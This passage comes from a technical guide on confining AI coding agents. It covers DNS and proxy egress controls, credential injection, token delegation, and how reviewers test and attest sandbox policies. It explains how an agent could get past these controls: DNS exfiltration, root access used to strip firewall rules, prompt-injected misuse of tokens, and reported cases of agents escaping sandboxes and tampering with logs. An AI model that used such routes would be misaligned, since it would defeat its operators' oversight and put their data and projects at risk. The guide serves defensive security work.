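The domain name system (DNS) translates a host's name into the numeric address needed to connect to it. DNS lookups usually travel separately from web traffic, so a rule about web connections doesn't cover them. In the npm example, the sandbox needs no DNS access because npm passes the name to the proxy, which looks it up. With GitHub's redirection, a program may look up the address itself before the firewall redirects its connection, so the agent's container needs some access to DNS.

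An agent that can make DNS lookups could leak data even if the proxy refused every web request. The agent could put small pieces of data in the names it looks up, and DNS servers may forward those names to the server responsible for the domain, which an attacker could run.

The products deal with this in different ways:

- V7 removes DNS from the sandbox, and the proxy does all the lookups.
- Docker gives the sandbox an internal lookup service that enforces the network policy, according to Docker.
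- GitHub and Cloudflare allow lookups only through chosen DNS servers. GitHub's default is Google's.
- INNOQ's developer left DNS open and plans to restrict it.

GitHub and Cloudflare both present their limits on which DNS servers an agent can use as protection against exfiltration. These limits stop the agent from querying an attacker's server directly. But a general-purpose DNS server will look up almost any name, and may contact the attacker's server to do so. The agent can therefore still send data out this way unless the permitted server refuses unlisted names. V7's and Docker's designs are stronger here because they control which names can be looked up for the sandbox. GitHub says covert channels are outside the threat model for GitHub Agentic Workflows.

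The proxy also needs to check the IP address that an allowed domain resolves to, because whoever controls the domain can point it to an internal address. A well-known danger is `169.254.169.254`, where many cloud machines can get information about themselves. On Amazon EC2, this can include temporary credentials. If the proxy checked only the name, it would let through a request to an allowed domain that resolves to this address.

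V7's proxy rejects a request if any address returned for the name is private or otherwise outside the public internet. If the request passes, the proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so a second lookup can't substitute another. Claude Code's proxy is less strict. It refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the cloud address above, but it permits private ranges that companies use for internal services. A developer may need this to reach a company's own package registry.

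Claude Code gained the check in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The check doesn't run when Claude Code passes connections to a company's proxy, because that proxy does the lookup. The proxy then needs its own check.

### Inside or outside the guest

The system inside a virtual machine is the guest, and the machine that runs it is the host. An agent may gain root access, meaning full control of the guest's operating system, through a software flaw or because the operator granted it. It can then rewrite the guest's firewall rules and stop its processes, so controls inside the guest no longer restrict it, but controls on the host still do.

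An agent can bypass a proxy it can't change if it can change the rules that send traffic there. In INNOQ's setup, the Squid proxy runs on the host, where the agent can't change it, but the rules that force traffic through Squid are inside the guest virtual machine. An agent with root access could remove those rules and use the virtual machine's ordinary internet connection. The network limit therefore holds only if the agent doesn't become root, so the developer gives it an account with few permissions and warns that only root should be able to change the rules.

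Docker gives the agent root privileges in its sandbox from the start, so that it can install packages and run its own containers. The design can allow this because a proxy on the host handles the sandbox's outgoing TCP traffic, according to Docker's *Security model*. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a simpler boundary, in which the virtual machine has no external network interface. Its only link is a vsock, a channel between guest and host, which connects to a proxy. The agent can't use root access in the guest to bypass the proxy because there is no other connection to turn on.

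Claude Cowork uses both kinds of control. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Two are outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if someone gained root access in the guest. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal. Pluto Security found no firewall rules in the guest, because the layers above it handle network security. Someone inspecting the guest from inside might therefore think it is unprotected, since the controls that matter aren't visible from there.

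Containers complicate the comparison because they share the host's kernel. Before the agent starts, GitHub's agent container gives up the privilege to change firewall rules. The firewall also fails closed. If the container's redirection rules fail to load, the host's rules still block direct connections, and if Squid crashes, connections time out. An attacker would need root access on the host to remove the last barrier. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets, and because each job starts on a fresh machine.

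A flaw in the kernel that a container shares with its host could give an agent inside the container that access. Claude Code's Linux sandbox also shares the host's kernel. gVisor is a program that makes such a flaw harder to reach by handling most of a container's kernel requests itself. A virtual machine provides more separation because it has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options. An agent could still attack the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

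Stronger isolation also makes a sandbox harder to monitor from outside. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Even controls on the host apply only to what runs inside the virtual machine. Cowork originally ran the whole agent there, but the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program to the host and left only the code it executes inside. Local MCP servers also run on the host, and the agent browses the web through the user's own Chrome browser, with the user's cookies and logged-in sessions. The sandbox's network limits don't cover those pages, just as they don't cover pages fetched by Claude Code's web-fetching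 tool.

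## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The bug-fixing agent has to present a GitHub token to upload its fix. Most such tokens are bearer credentials, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them, so a thief can use a stolen copy. But a proxy that can decrypt the agent's requests can also change them, so it can add the token after a request has left the sandbox.

### Four ways to give an agent access

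| | What the sandbox holds | Who holds the secret, and for how long | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a variable or file | The key | Every program in the sandbox, until the key expires or someone revokes it | The key, usable from any machine |
| Short-lived token | Proof of identity and an access token | The sandbox, for the tokens' short lifetimes | Access until the tokens expire |
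| Placeholder | A random string | The proxy, for as long as the operator keeps the key | A string that works only through the proxy |
| Full injection | Nothing | The proxy, for as long as the operator keeps the key | No secret at all |

Storing the key in the sandbox is the simplest method and is still common. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets in ad-hoc ways. An audit described in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found keys across a fleet of healthcare agents, in shell startup files, project folders and configuration files that any user could read. Even read-only access to a project can expose keys, so Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to leave out of the sandbox, such as `.env` and `.npmrc`.

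Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a key pasted into a chat can also spread to the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes. They cite earlier research which found that many secrets published by mistake in public GitHub projects still worked long afterwards.

Workload identity replaces the stored key with proof of which program is requesting access. A workload is a running program, such as one agent's container. The platform gives it a signed identity token, which it exchanges for a short-lived access token. According to Cloudflare, the platform can invalidate the identity token when the agent's job ends, but many services don't accept such tokens, so platforms have to build their own exchange. The agent still holds a usable access token until it expires, and a short lifetime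 does little against an automated attack that uses the token immediately.

The other two methods, full injection and placeholders, keep the secret in the proxy. Placeholders are for programs that won't run without a key. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* recommends full injection when the platform knows the whole header in advance, and a placeholder when third-party code has to build the header itself. With full injection, the proxy authenticates every matching request, whichever program sent it, while a placeholder limits this to requests that contain the right string. This adds only a little protection, since any program that can read the placeholder can send it.

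### Injecting the GitHub token

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs in a Cloudflare sandbox. The developer has stored the GitHub token with an outbound Worker, Cloudflare's name for the handler program outside the sandbox. An upload then goes like this:

1. The agent runs `git push`, and Git sends a request to `github.com` without a credential.
2. A process outside the sandbox decrypts the request through TLS termination.
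3. Cloudflare checks the denied and allowed hosts, then passes the request to the handler for `github.com`.
4. The handler copies the request, reads the token from its own settings and adds it to the copy as a header.
5. The handler forwards the copy over a new encrypted connection. GitHub checks the token and its scope, accepts the upload and replies.

Git receives the reply without ever holding the token. According to Cloudflare, the handler can also look up a different token for each sandbox, so two agents don't have to share one.

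Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes an open-source implementation that uses placeholders. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, can run commands in a Docker container while iron-proxy runs on the host. Hermes sets this up for the keys of model providers, but iron-proxy's rules can cover other services. For the GitHub token, it would work like this:

1. The operator keeps the real token on the host and creates a random placeholder. A rule links the two, names `api.github.com` as the destination and tells the proxy which header to search.
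2. The container starts with the placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a variable from which GitHub's command-line tool reads its token.
3. The agent uses that tool to propose its fix to the project's maintainers. The tool puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header.
4. iron-proxy checks the destination against its allowlist, decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
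5. iron-proxy encrypts the request again, forwards it and records it in a log.

iron-proxy also has an inject mode, which adds the secret without a placeholder, as Cloudflare's handler does.

Because Hermes relies on proxy variables to send traffic to iron-proxy, a program can bypass the proxy. It then avoids the allowlist but still can't see the token, because the container has only the placeholder. By default, Hermes does not start a container if the proxy is enabled but not running. If the operator turns this check off and the proxy isn't running, Hermes puts the real keys in the container.

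The real token must also be out of the agent's reach. fnox's *Credential proxy* describes another open-source tool that gives an agent a placeholder for `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but warns that the tool doesn't stop other access by the same user. An agent running under the developer's account might therefore find the real token wherever the developer stores it.

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether their company's product keeps a GitHub token hidden from an agent. From inside a sandbox, they made an authenticated request to GitHub without supplying a token. They then searched the environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers their program had prepared, and found no token. They also contacted three websites that send back whatever headers they receive. The agent could have read the token in the replies if the product had added it to those requests, but the replies didn't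 contain it.

All 16 checks in the study passed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the vendor tested its own product with a few checks it chose itself, which left out cases such as redirects. An economic data service also rejected one connection because the product sent the key in a header instead of the web address. No secret leaked, but a proxy can evidently keep a key safe and still present it incorrectly.

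Storing many secrets in one place also makes that place a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their applications and advised affected users to replace them.

### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one, and revocation means disabling a secret before it expires. If the key is in the sandbox, the operator has to deliver each new key to every running sandbox. With Cloudflare's handler, the developer changes the key in one place, and the next request uses the new key. iron-proxy can read a new key when it restarts or, with some secret stores, at regular intervals.

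Placeholders need replacing less often because they are useless without the proxy. When a Hermes user does replace them, running containers keep the old placeholders, and their requests fail until someone restarts the containers.

A proxy can also fetch short-lived tokens as it needs them. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes how this works in LangSmith, a platform for building and running agents. If the proxy has no token for a destination, it requests one from a server that the customer runs, then reuses it for a period the customer sets. If the server fails to supply a token, the proxy refuses the agent's request. Because the proxy reuses tokens, it may keep using one after the customer's server has stopped issuing tokens to that agent.

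A Cloudflare developer can remove the GitHub handler from the proxy after setup, which ends the sandbox's authenticated access but doesn't revoke the token. If someone has a copy, GitHub has to disable the token. The agent can also keep sending requests to GitHub without the token if `github.com` is still on the allowlist.

### Where injection needs other means

Injection into encrypted web traffic depends on TLS termination, so it fails with programs that pin their certificates. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists these as unsupported, along with programs that don't trust the proxy's certificate authority. Anthropic describes an alternative in which a tool outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. For example, the bug-fixing agent could call a Git tool to upload its changes, and a program on the host would add the token. This avoids decrypting the agent's traffic but requires a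 tool for each service.

Replacing a placeholder in the request doesn't work when requests are signed. A program that uses Amazon's cloud computes a signature for each request with its secret key, and Amazon checks the signature. The key itself is never sent. If the program has only a placeholder, it signs with the wrong key, and the proxy finds no placeholder in the request to replace. Google's cloud has a similar scheme, in which a program uses a private key from a file to obtain access tokens. If a user has set up either kind of credential, Hermes leaves the real one in the container and shows a warning.

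iron-proxy's *Changelog* describes a solution for Amazon: the program signs with a fake key, and the proxy signs the request again with the real one. The proxy can also get its Amazon and Google credentials through workload identity, so the operator doesn't have to store a permanent key there.

Cloudflare's handlers see only web traffic, so they can't add a password to a database login or a key to an SSH session, a common way to control a remote machine. With iron-proxy's experimental support for Postgres databases, the agent logs in to the proxy with one password and the proxy logs in to the database with another. For SSH, *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that performs the remote action for the agent, and describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it. The bug-fixing agent can avoid the problem by using Git over HTTPS instead of SSH.

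Sandbox0 also doesn't support older programs that must read a fixed key from a file or environment variable. A placeholder may be enough if the program only sends the key in a web request. But a program that uses the key itself, for example to decrypt a file, needs the real one. The operator can then run that program outside the sandbox or give it a narrowly scoped key that expires soon.

### The confused deputy

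Having the proxy inject the token keeps an attacker from stealing it, but the attacker can still trick the agent into misusing it. Suppose a malicious bug report persuades the agent to delete a branch, which is a separate line of work in the project. The agent sends the request, the proxy adds the token, and GitHub deletes the branch because the request looks legitimate.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same weakness in a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, had given its compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler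 did, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't keep them apart. His solution is a capability, which identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

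Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends a similar design for small AI-generated programs. The developer blocks all internet access and gives the program direct connections to only the resources it needs. But capabilities help less when the deputy is a language model. The compiler's programmers could specify which authority to use for each file, whereas a deceived agent may use the correct capability for the wrong purpose, such as adding sabotaged code to the project it is supposed to fix.

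Once an operator has ruled out theft, the possible damage depends mainly on the token's scope. Suppose one sandbox contains a token that can change a single project, while another has a proxy that injects the developer's own login. Someone who steals the narrow token can damage one project until the token is revoked. An attacker who deceives the agent in the second sandbox can damage every project the developer can change, even though the login never enters the sandbox.

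Kenney and colleagues make a similar assessment. They score threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale of one to five. They estimate that moving credentials into a vault reduces the risk of an agent sending a credential to the wrong site from 20 to 4, but reduces the risk from an overly broad credential only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions rather than measurements, but it makes sense that the second reduction is smaller, because moving a token doesn't change what GitHub lets it do.

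Keeping the token in the proxy still limits misuse. An attacker who controls the agent can use the token only through the proxy and loses access when the sandbox shuts down. The proxy can also log requests and limit their number. The operator can reduce the remaining risk by getting a token for just one project, or separate tokens for reading and writing. If a service offers only broad tokens, the proxy can add the token only to selected requests, as LangSmith can for particular paths on GitHub's API. A later section covers rules for single operations.

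### Approving each use of a secret

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a way for users to authorise a particular use of a secret. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol gives the secret to a custodian, which can be a proxy on the user's machine. If the bug-fixing agent wanted to upload its code, the protocol would work like this:

1. The agent makes its usual request, but with a reference to the GitHub token in place of the token.
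2. The system turns the request into a standard description, o, that includes everything affecting what the request is allowed to do. The custodian adds a random number, r, which it will accept only once.
3. The user's device displays the operation. If the user approves, a passkey on the device signs the value β below, and the device derives a key that can unlock the stored token.
4. The custodian recalculates β and checks the signature. If it is valid, the custodian unlocks the token, sends the request and returns the result to the agent.

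The signed value is:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

H is a hash function, which reduces data to a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label identifies what the signature is for. If an attacker changes the operation after the user approves it, β changes too and the signature no longer matches. The single-use number prevents an attacker from reusing the approval.

The description also sets when the approval expires and how many times the custodian may perform the operation. A user might approve a sensitive action for a single use, but allow unlimited calls to the model's API until the approval expires.

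Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol satisfies six of their seven security properties, assuming that standard cryptography is secure, the description is complete and the user's device displays it accurately. The seventh, protecting the secret from someone who can read the custodian's memory, requires special hardware.

In a test on one machine, a call through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The researchers ran each kind of call 100 times with a software imitation of a passkey, so these times exclude the time a person needs to decide. They didn't test the protocol with a live agent or measure how many approvals users would face.

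That burden could decide whether the protocol is useful. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a SUDP custodian also performs a dangerous operation if the user approves it. To approve an upload sensibly, the user would have to examine the code as well as the destination. Longer-lasting approvals interrupt the user less often, but a deceived agent can again misuse the secret within an approval's limits without asking anyone.

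### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The bug-fixing agent might ask a sub-agent to run the tests, and the simplest approach is to give it the same token. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that by default none of them restricts what a sub-agent can do with the access it receives. The paper bases this finding on a scripted test of LangGraph and an inspection of the other two toolkits' code.

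They propose a broker that checks every action outside the model. When an agent delegates a task, the broker issues a new token whose permissions must be a subset of the old ones:

new permissions ⊆ old permissions

If the bug-fixing agent can read and write one project, it can obtain a read-only token for the sub-agent. A malicious test file might lead the sub-agent to try to change the code, but the broker would reject the request. The sub-agent can't remove the restriction because that would invalidate the token's signature. Each token also expires quickly and works only for the agent whose workload identity it names. Revoking a token disables every token derived from it.

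Dantuluri and Sundi wrote the broker in about 160 lines of Python. They compared it with a simple system they also built, in which all agents share a broad token and the model decides what to do. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack that succeeded against the simple system. It resisted 11 attacks on its own design and also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens it was tested with. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with 8,100 without it.

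The difference between 1.5 and 8,100 mostly reflects how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation. They created 8,100 possible actions, gave the simple system a token for all of them and assigned sub-agents very small tasks. They acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices, and emphasise instead that the broker limits a sub-agent to its task however large the environment becomes. This follows from the design, but real permissions are harder to define than the simulated ones. The tests didn't include a language model, and the code hasn't been released. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

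In another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the broker depends on the platform to protect that identity as carefully as it would a key. The broker also can't detect whether an agent is using its permissions for the intended purpose. If the bug-fixing agent gives a sub-agent permission to edit the project, an attacker can still trick the sub-agent into inserting harmful code.

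## What can a reviewer learn from the declaration, and what has to be tested?

A company that wants to use the bug-fixing agent may first ask a security engineer to review what the agent can reach. The engineer can read the ten-line policy in a minute. They can answer some questions from the policy and its history, but questions about the running system require testing.

### What the policy and its history show

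The reviewer can answer four questions without running anything:

- Which destinations may the agent contact? The policy lists GitHub, the npm registry and Anthropic's API. If the platform merges several layers, the reviewer needs all of them to work out the effective allowlist.
- Which secrets may it use, and where? The proxy may add `project-token` to requests for GitHub and `model-key` to requests for the API. The reviewer has to look up each credential's scope with the service that issued it.
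- Who approved each entry? If the policy is in the project's repository, the history shows who proposed each line and who agreed to it. A developer's local settings may have no such record.
- What has changed since the last review? The reviewer can compare the current version with the last one they approved.

Suppose a developer proposes this change, in which a plus marks a new line and a minus a deleted one:

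```diff
   - host: registry.npmjs.org
     port: 443
-    methods: [GET]
+  - host: "*.s3.amazonaws.com"
+    port: 443
```

The new entry covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent, so a careful reviewer would question it. The deleted line is easier to overlook, but removing its GET limit lets the agent send data to the registry as well as download from it.

A comparison of the project's file can miss changes elsewhere. The organisation's list or a vendor's preset may have grown while the file stayed the same. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the effective allowlists before and after:

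new hosts = E(new) ∖ E(old)

Here the result is `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. E contains only hosts, so the deleted GET limit doesn't appear in the result. The reviewer also has to compare methods, ports and credentials.

An entry can also stay the same while the program it names changes. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories with configuration files for coding agents. Among the 1,063 agent setups that configured MCP servers, 24.5% named a server package without specifying an exact version. Such a setup may run different code next month, and a reviewer comparing its configuration then with today's would see no difference. If the configuration specifies an exact version, each update appears as a change to that entry. The sample favours projects that advertise agent tools, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

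### Approving and checking changes

GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for every change to `agent-config.yml`. A project does this by using a `CODEOWNERS` file, which names the people who must approve changes to particular files, and by blocking direct changes to the default branch. The `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too, because anyone who could edit it without approval could remove the requirement.

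This approval matters for more than the list of domains, because GitLab also runs the setup script in `agent-config.yml` outside the sandbox, under the identity of whoever starts the agent. The script's environment contains that person's GitLab token, a Git password and a service token. A developer who can change the file without review can therefore run commands with a colleague's credentials.

The person who approves a policy also has to understand it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Policies that the participants wrote themselves gave weaker protection. Most of their rules told the system to ask them later, and during the run they approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. Such rules only postpone the decision to a permission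 prompt, and users read prompts less carefully the more of them they see.

Automatic checks can help the reviewer by flagging:

- a policy that allows unlisted hosts
- a wildcard that covers domains where strangers can rent or create space
- a denied entry that never takes effect because an earlier rule matches first
- a credential that the proxy may send to every allowed host
- an entry that no logged connection has used for months

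Such a check has to interpret each rule as the product does. Kapner and colleagues at first counted broad permission to use `find`, a file search tool, as permission to run any command, because `find` can start other programs. But according to Claude Code's documentation, the permission doesn't cover that use. The team's second program, written to check the scanner, made the same mistake. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. A check of domain lists could go wrong in the same way, because products interpret the same entry differently.

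### What the file can't show

Even a perfect policy has no effect if enforcement is off. For example, GitLab by default runs a job without a sandbox if it can't create one.

The agent may also have a route that the policy doesn't cover, such as a web-fetching tool outside the sandbox. The platform may run agents in several ways and enforce the policy in only some of them. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes sandbox isolation for agents that run in jobs on its build machines, but elsewhere GitLab relies mainly on human approval unless somebody restricts the agent's tools.

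A list of hosts doesn't show what an allowed service can do. *SkillGuard* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against declared permissions, failed to stop an agent from forwarding every incoming email to an outside address, because forwarding used the same permissions the email tool had declared for sending ordinary messages. An agent that took control of an allowed service could also use any connections that service has.

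### Five levels of evidence

Kapner and colleagues separate the existence of a declaration from its documented meaning and from its use in a real deployment, which their scan did not measure. A reviewer of a sandbox can divide the evidence further:

| Evidence | What the reviewer has | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The ten-line policy | No program enforces it |
| Configured | The running proxy's settings, which match the policy | Traffic takes another route |
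| Observed in logs | A record of the connections that the proxy allowed and refused | Nobody has tried a forbidden connection, or the log is incomplete |
| Tested | A forbidden request that failed and an allowed one that succeeded | An untested route is open, or the system has changed since |
| Attested by hardware | Proof of which software started and which policy it loaded | The software has a flaw |

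The order is a rough guide. Attestation is harder to forge than a test report, but it only identifies the software and doesn't show that the software works correctly. A test might reveal a flaw in the proxy that attestation would not, so a careful reviewer would want both.

### What logs show, and what isolation hides

If the proxy's log for the past month contains connections only to the three allowed hosts, the allowlist may be working, or the proxy may allow everything and the agent never tried to reach any other host. A logged refusal is better evidence because it shows that the proxy blocked at least one request.

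Logs are most useful for reconstructing what an agent did. For each agent session, GitLab records the user's prompt, the tools the agent called, the model it used and the project it changed. A company can download a copy that nobody can alter or send the events to its security monitoring system. But Anthropic warns that if hostile text has caused an agent to steal data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before the model reads them.

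Isolation can also deprive a company of monitoring it already had. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for suspicious activity, but Anthropic acknowledges that this software can't see inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs instead, which may help an investigation but come too late to stop an attack in progress. The logs also come from the product under review, so they aren't an independent record as the endpoint software's were. A company that runs its own egress proxy can still record connections independently, but not what happens inside the virtual machine.

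### Testing the bug-fixing agent

Suppose the whole agent runs in a sandbox under the ten-line policy, and the proxy replaces placeholders with the real credentials. The reviewer could test the main claims like this:

| Claim | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the hosts it needs | Make a normal request to each of the three hosts | All three requests succeed |
| It can't reach other hosts | Request a page from a working website that the policy doesn't list | The proxy refuses and logs the request |
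| The limit applies to every tool | Repeat the request through each tool, including any MCP servers | Every attempt fails |
| Traffic can't avoid the proxy | Turn off the proxy variables and connect to an allowed host | The connection fails |
| The registry entry allows only downloads | Send a harmless POST request to the registry | The proxy refuses it |
| The sandbox contains no readable secret | Put a dummy key in the developer's home folder, then search the sandbox's readable files and environment variables for it and for the real credentials | The search finds only placeholders |
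| The agent can't widen its own policy | Add a host to the policy from inside the sandbox and start a new run | The new host stays blocked |
| The job stops if the sandbox can't start | Start the job on a test machine that lacks the sandbox program | The job fails before the agent runs |

The successful requests are as important as the failures. If the test machine has no internet connection, every forbidden request fails and the sandbox appears to work. For the same reason, the unlisted website has to be online and reachable from outside the sandbox.

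Some products would fail the test for secrets under their default settings. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, so the search would find the dummy key. GitLab leaves the tokens it needs for Git inside the sandbox, so the reviewer has to judge whether the tokens' scopes and lifetimes make this acceptable.

A passed test covers only the route it tried, at the time of the test. Testing five destinations with four tools and two methods takes 40 tests, and five destinations are still a tiny sample of the internet. Finding one open route disproves the claim that an agent can't reach other hosts, but the claim can't be proved by testing routes one at a time. The reviewer also needs a reason to expect the untested routes to be closed, such as a sandbox whose only connection leads to the proxy. The direct connection in the table is more informative than trying another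 website because it tests that reason.

Test results also go out of date, so the reviewer should repeat the tests after changes to the policy, the platform or the machine image. A later section describes OpenAI's continuous testing.

### GitLab's self-testing flow

In *How to verify your GitLab Duo Agent Platform sandbox rules*, GitLab says that the rules for its sandbox are simple to state but easy to get wrong. For example, a project's owner may not know whether the organisation's settings override the project's allowlist. GitLab therefore published Sandbox Probe, an agent job that tests the sandbox it runs in.

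In this job, the agent runs two scripts and posts their output as comments on the issue where the user requested the test. One script compares expected results with actual ones, and the other posts the raw output as evidence. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, so the report doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

According to GitLab, the first script runs 14 checks in three groups. The first group compares the expected rules with the settings the sandbox loaded. The second tries to write to permitted and protected folders. GitLab's default image runs the job as root, which could normally write anywhere, so a blocked write is good evidence that the sandbox is active. The third group contacts five domains through the proxy, each in three ways.

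The test project turned on GitLab's recommended domains, allowed `example.com` and denied `pypi.org`, a host for Python packages. On 16 October 2026, GitLab's tester ran the probe in flexible mode, which accepts the project's additions, and in strict mode, which ignores them:

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | GitLab always allows it |
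| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | It is a recommended domain |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | The project denies it |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | Only flexible mode accepts the project's allowlist |
| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | No list contains it |

All 14 checks matched the expected results in both modes. They also matched in November, when the tester repeated the flexible run with a newer version of the probe. That version first reports whether the sandbox is active, because the other results mean little if it isn't.

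The `pypi.org` result confirms that a denial overrides the recommended list. But the proxy returns the same message, `blocked-by-allowlist`, for every refused domain, so the tester needs the settings as well as the network test to tell which rule blocked the request.

GitLab lists several gaps in what the probe tests. The probe can't test the rule against reading the folder that normally contains SSH keys, because the default image has no such folder. It also leaves out traffic to the local machine, private networks and link-local addresses, because that traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. Link-local addresses include `169.254.169.254`, where some cloud machines can obtain credentials. The 14 matches therefore don't show whether an agent could reach that address, and a reviewer whose build machines run in a cloud should test this separately.

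Users can replace the five domains with their own and specify the expected result for each. The bug-fixing agent's reviewer could list the three allowed hosts and a few forbidden ones. The probe doesn't deliberately break the sandbox to see whether the job stops, so that needs a separate test. GitLab 19.6 added the setting that should make the job fail in that case.

### Airlock and hardware attestation

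A test result is convincing only to someone who trusts the tester and the machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system that lets an outsider check which policy confines an agent. For example, a booking website could verify that a request comes from an agent under a known policy. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describe a prototype and cite reports of agents that escaped sandboxes, disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

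Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer that hosts them. The agent and its tools run in one, and the programs that enforce the policy run in the other, the Airlock VM. The user supplies three inputs: a network policy that lists permitted destinations, a file policy that lists readable and writable paths, and the agent's credentials. If the bug-fixing agent connects to GitHub, the following happens:

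1. A helper program in the agent's virtual machine passes the request to the Airlock VM.
2. The Airlock VM checks the destination and the HTTP method against the network policy.
3. It records the new connection in a ledger outside the computer and waits for a receipt.
4. It opens the connection through its own network card and replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one.

The agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk of its own, so even if the agent takes over the machine's operating system, it still has to send network and file requests to the Airlock VM. An ordinary virtual machine with a proxy on the host gives similar protection as long as the host isn't compromised. Airlock is designed to keep working even if an attacker controls the host.

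An outsider's evidence begins with attestation, in which the platform's firmware issues a token with a fingerprint of the software that started in the Airlock VM. The token also shows which virtual machine contains the agent and confirms that this machine can share memory only with the Airlock VM. A further fingerprint identifies the key used to write to the ledger, so the outsider can check that the ledger's entries come from the attested software. The ledger includes the hash of each network and file policy that the Airlock VM loaded, along with the policy itself, and the outsider can compare these hashes with those of the approved policies.

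Each record in the log contains a hash of the one before it:

record(i) = (i, event(i), H(record(i − 1)))

If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the value in the next record. An attacker who controlled the Airlock VM could recalculate the whole chain, so Airlock also sends the records and their hashes to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that only accepts additions. The attacker could then hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups. New encrypted web connections can't be hidden this way because they wait for the ledger's receipt. When nothing happens, Airlock still writes a record every ten seconds, so a reviewer can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

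Abdollahi and colleagues measured the slowdown on 12 agent tasks, running each six times per setup. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the ordinary version of the same software, 91.4 with Airlock, and 95.0 with Airlock and its ledger, a total increase of about 11%. Most of the task time was spent waiting for the model. Local work alone took 33% longer, even without the ledger. Each new encrypted connection was delayed about a quarter of a second while waiting for its receipt. Throughput for large data transfers was 51–70% lower between the two virtual machines than between programs in the same one.

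These figures are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. The researchers tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software. The prototype shows that the design can run real agent software, but it doesn't show how well the protection holds on finished hardware.

Airlock's guarantees still depend on the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a full Linux kernel and the programs that interpret the agent's requests. They also depend on the user to choose a sensible policy and on the ledger service to preserve its records. The design reduces hidden communication with the host but can't rule it out, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or misuse of permitted services. If the policy allows uploads to GitHub, Airlock can prove that the agent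 connected to GitHub under that policy, but not that it uploaded the right code.

The log could partly make up for a company's lost view into the agent's virtual machine. It covers network connections and file operations, and the agent can't alter it. But it summarises reads and writes, and doesn't show what the agent computed between them.

### Do declarations stay accurate?

Even an attested policy may grant more than the agent needs. Unnecessary entries tend to stay because they don't cause failures, whereas a missing entry makes a download fail and somebody adds it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how permissions accumulate as developers add features and don't shrink when developers remove those features. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

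Phone apps had a similar problem. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) found that many Android apps requested permissions they didn't use. But Android enforced its permissions, so an app's list was at least an upper limit on the permissions it could use.

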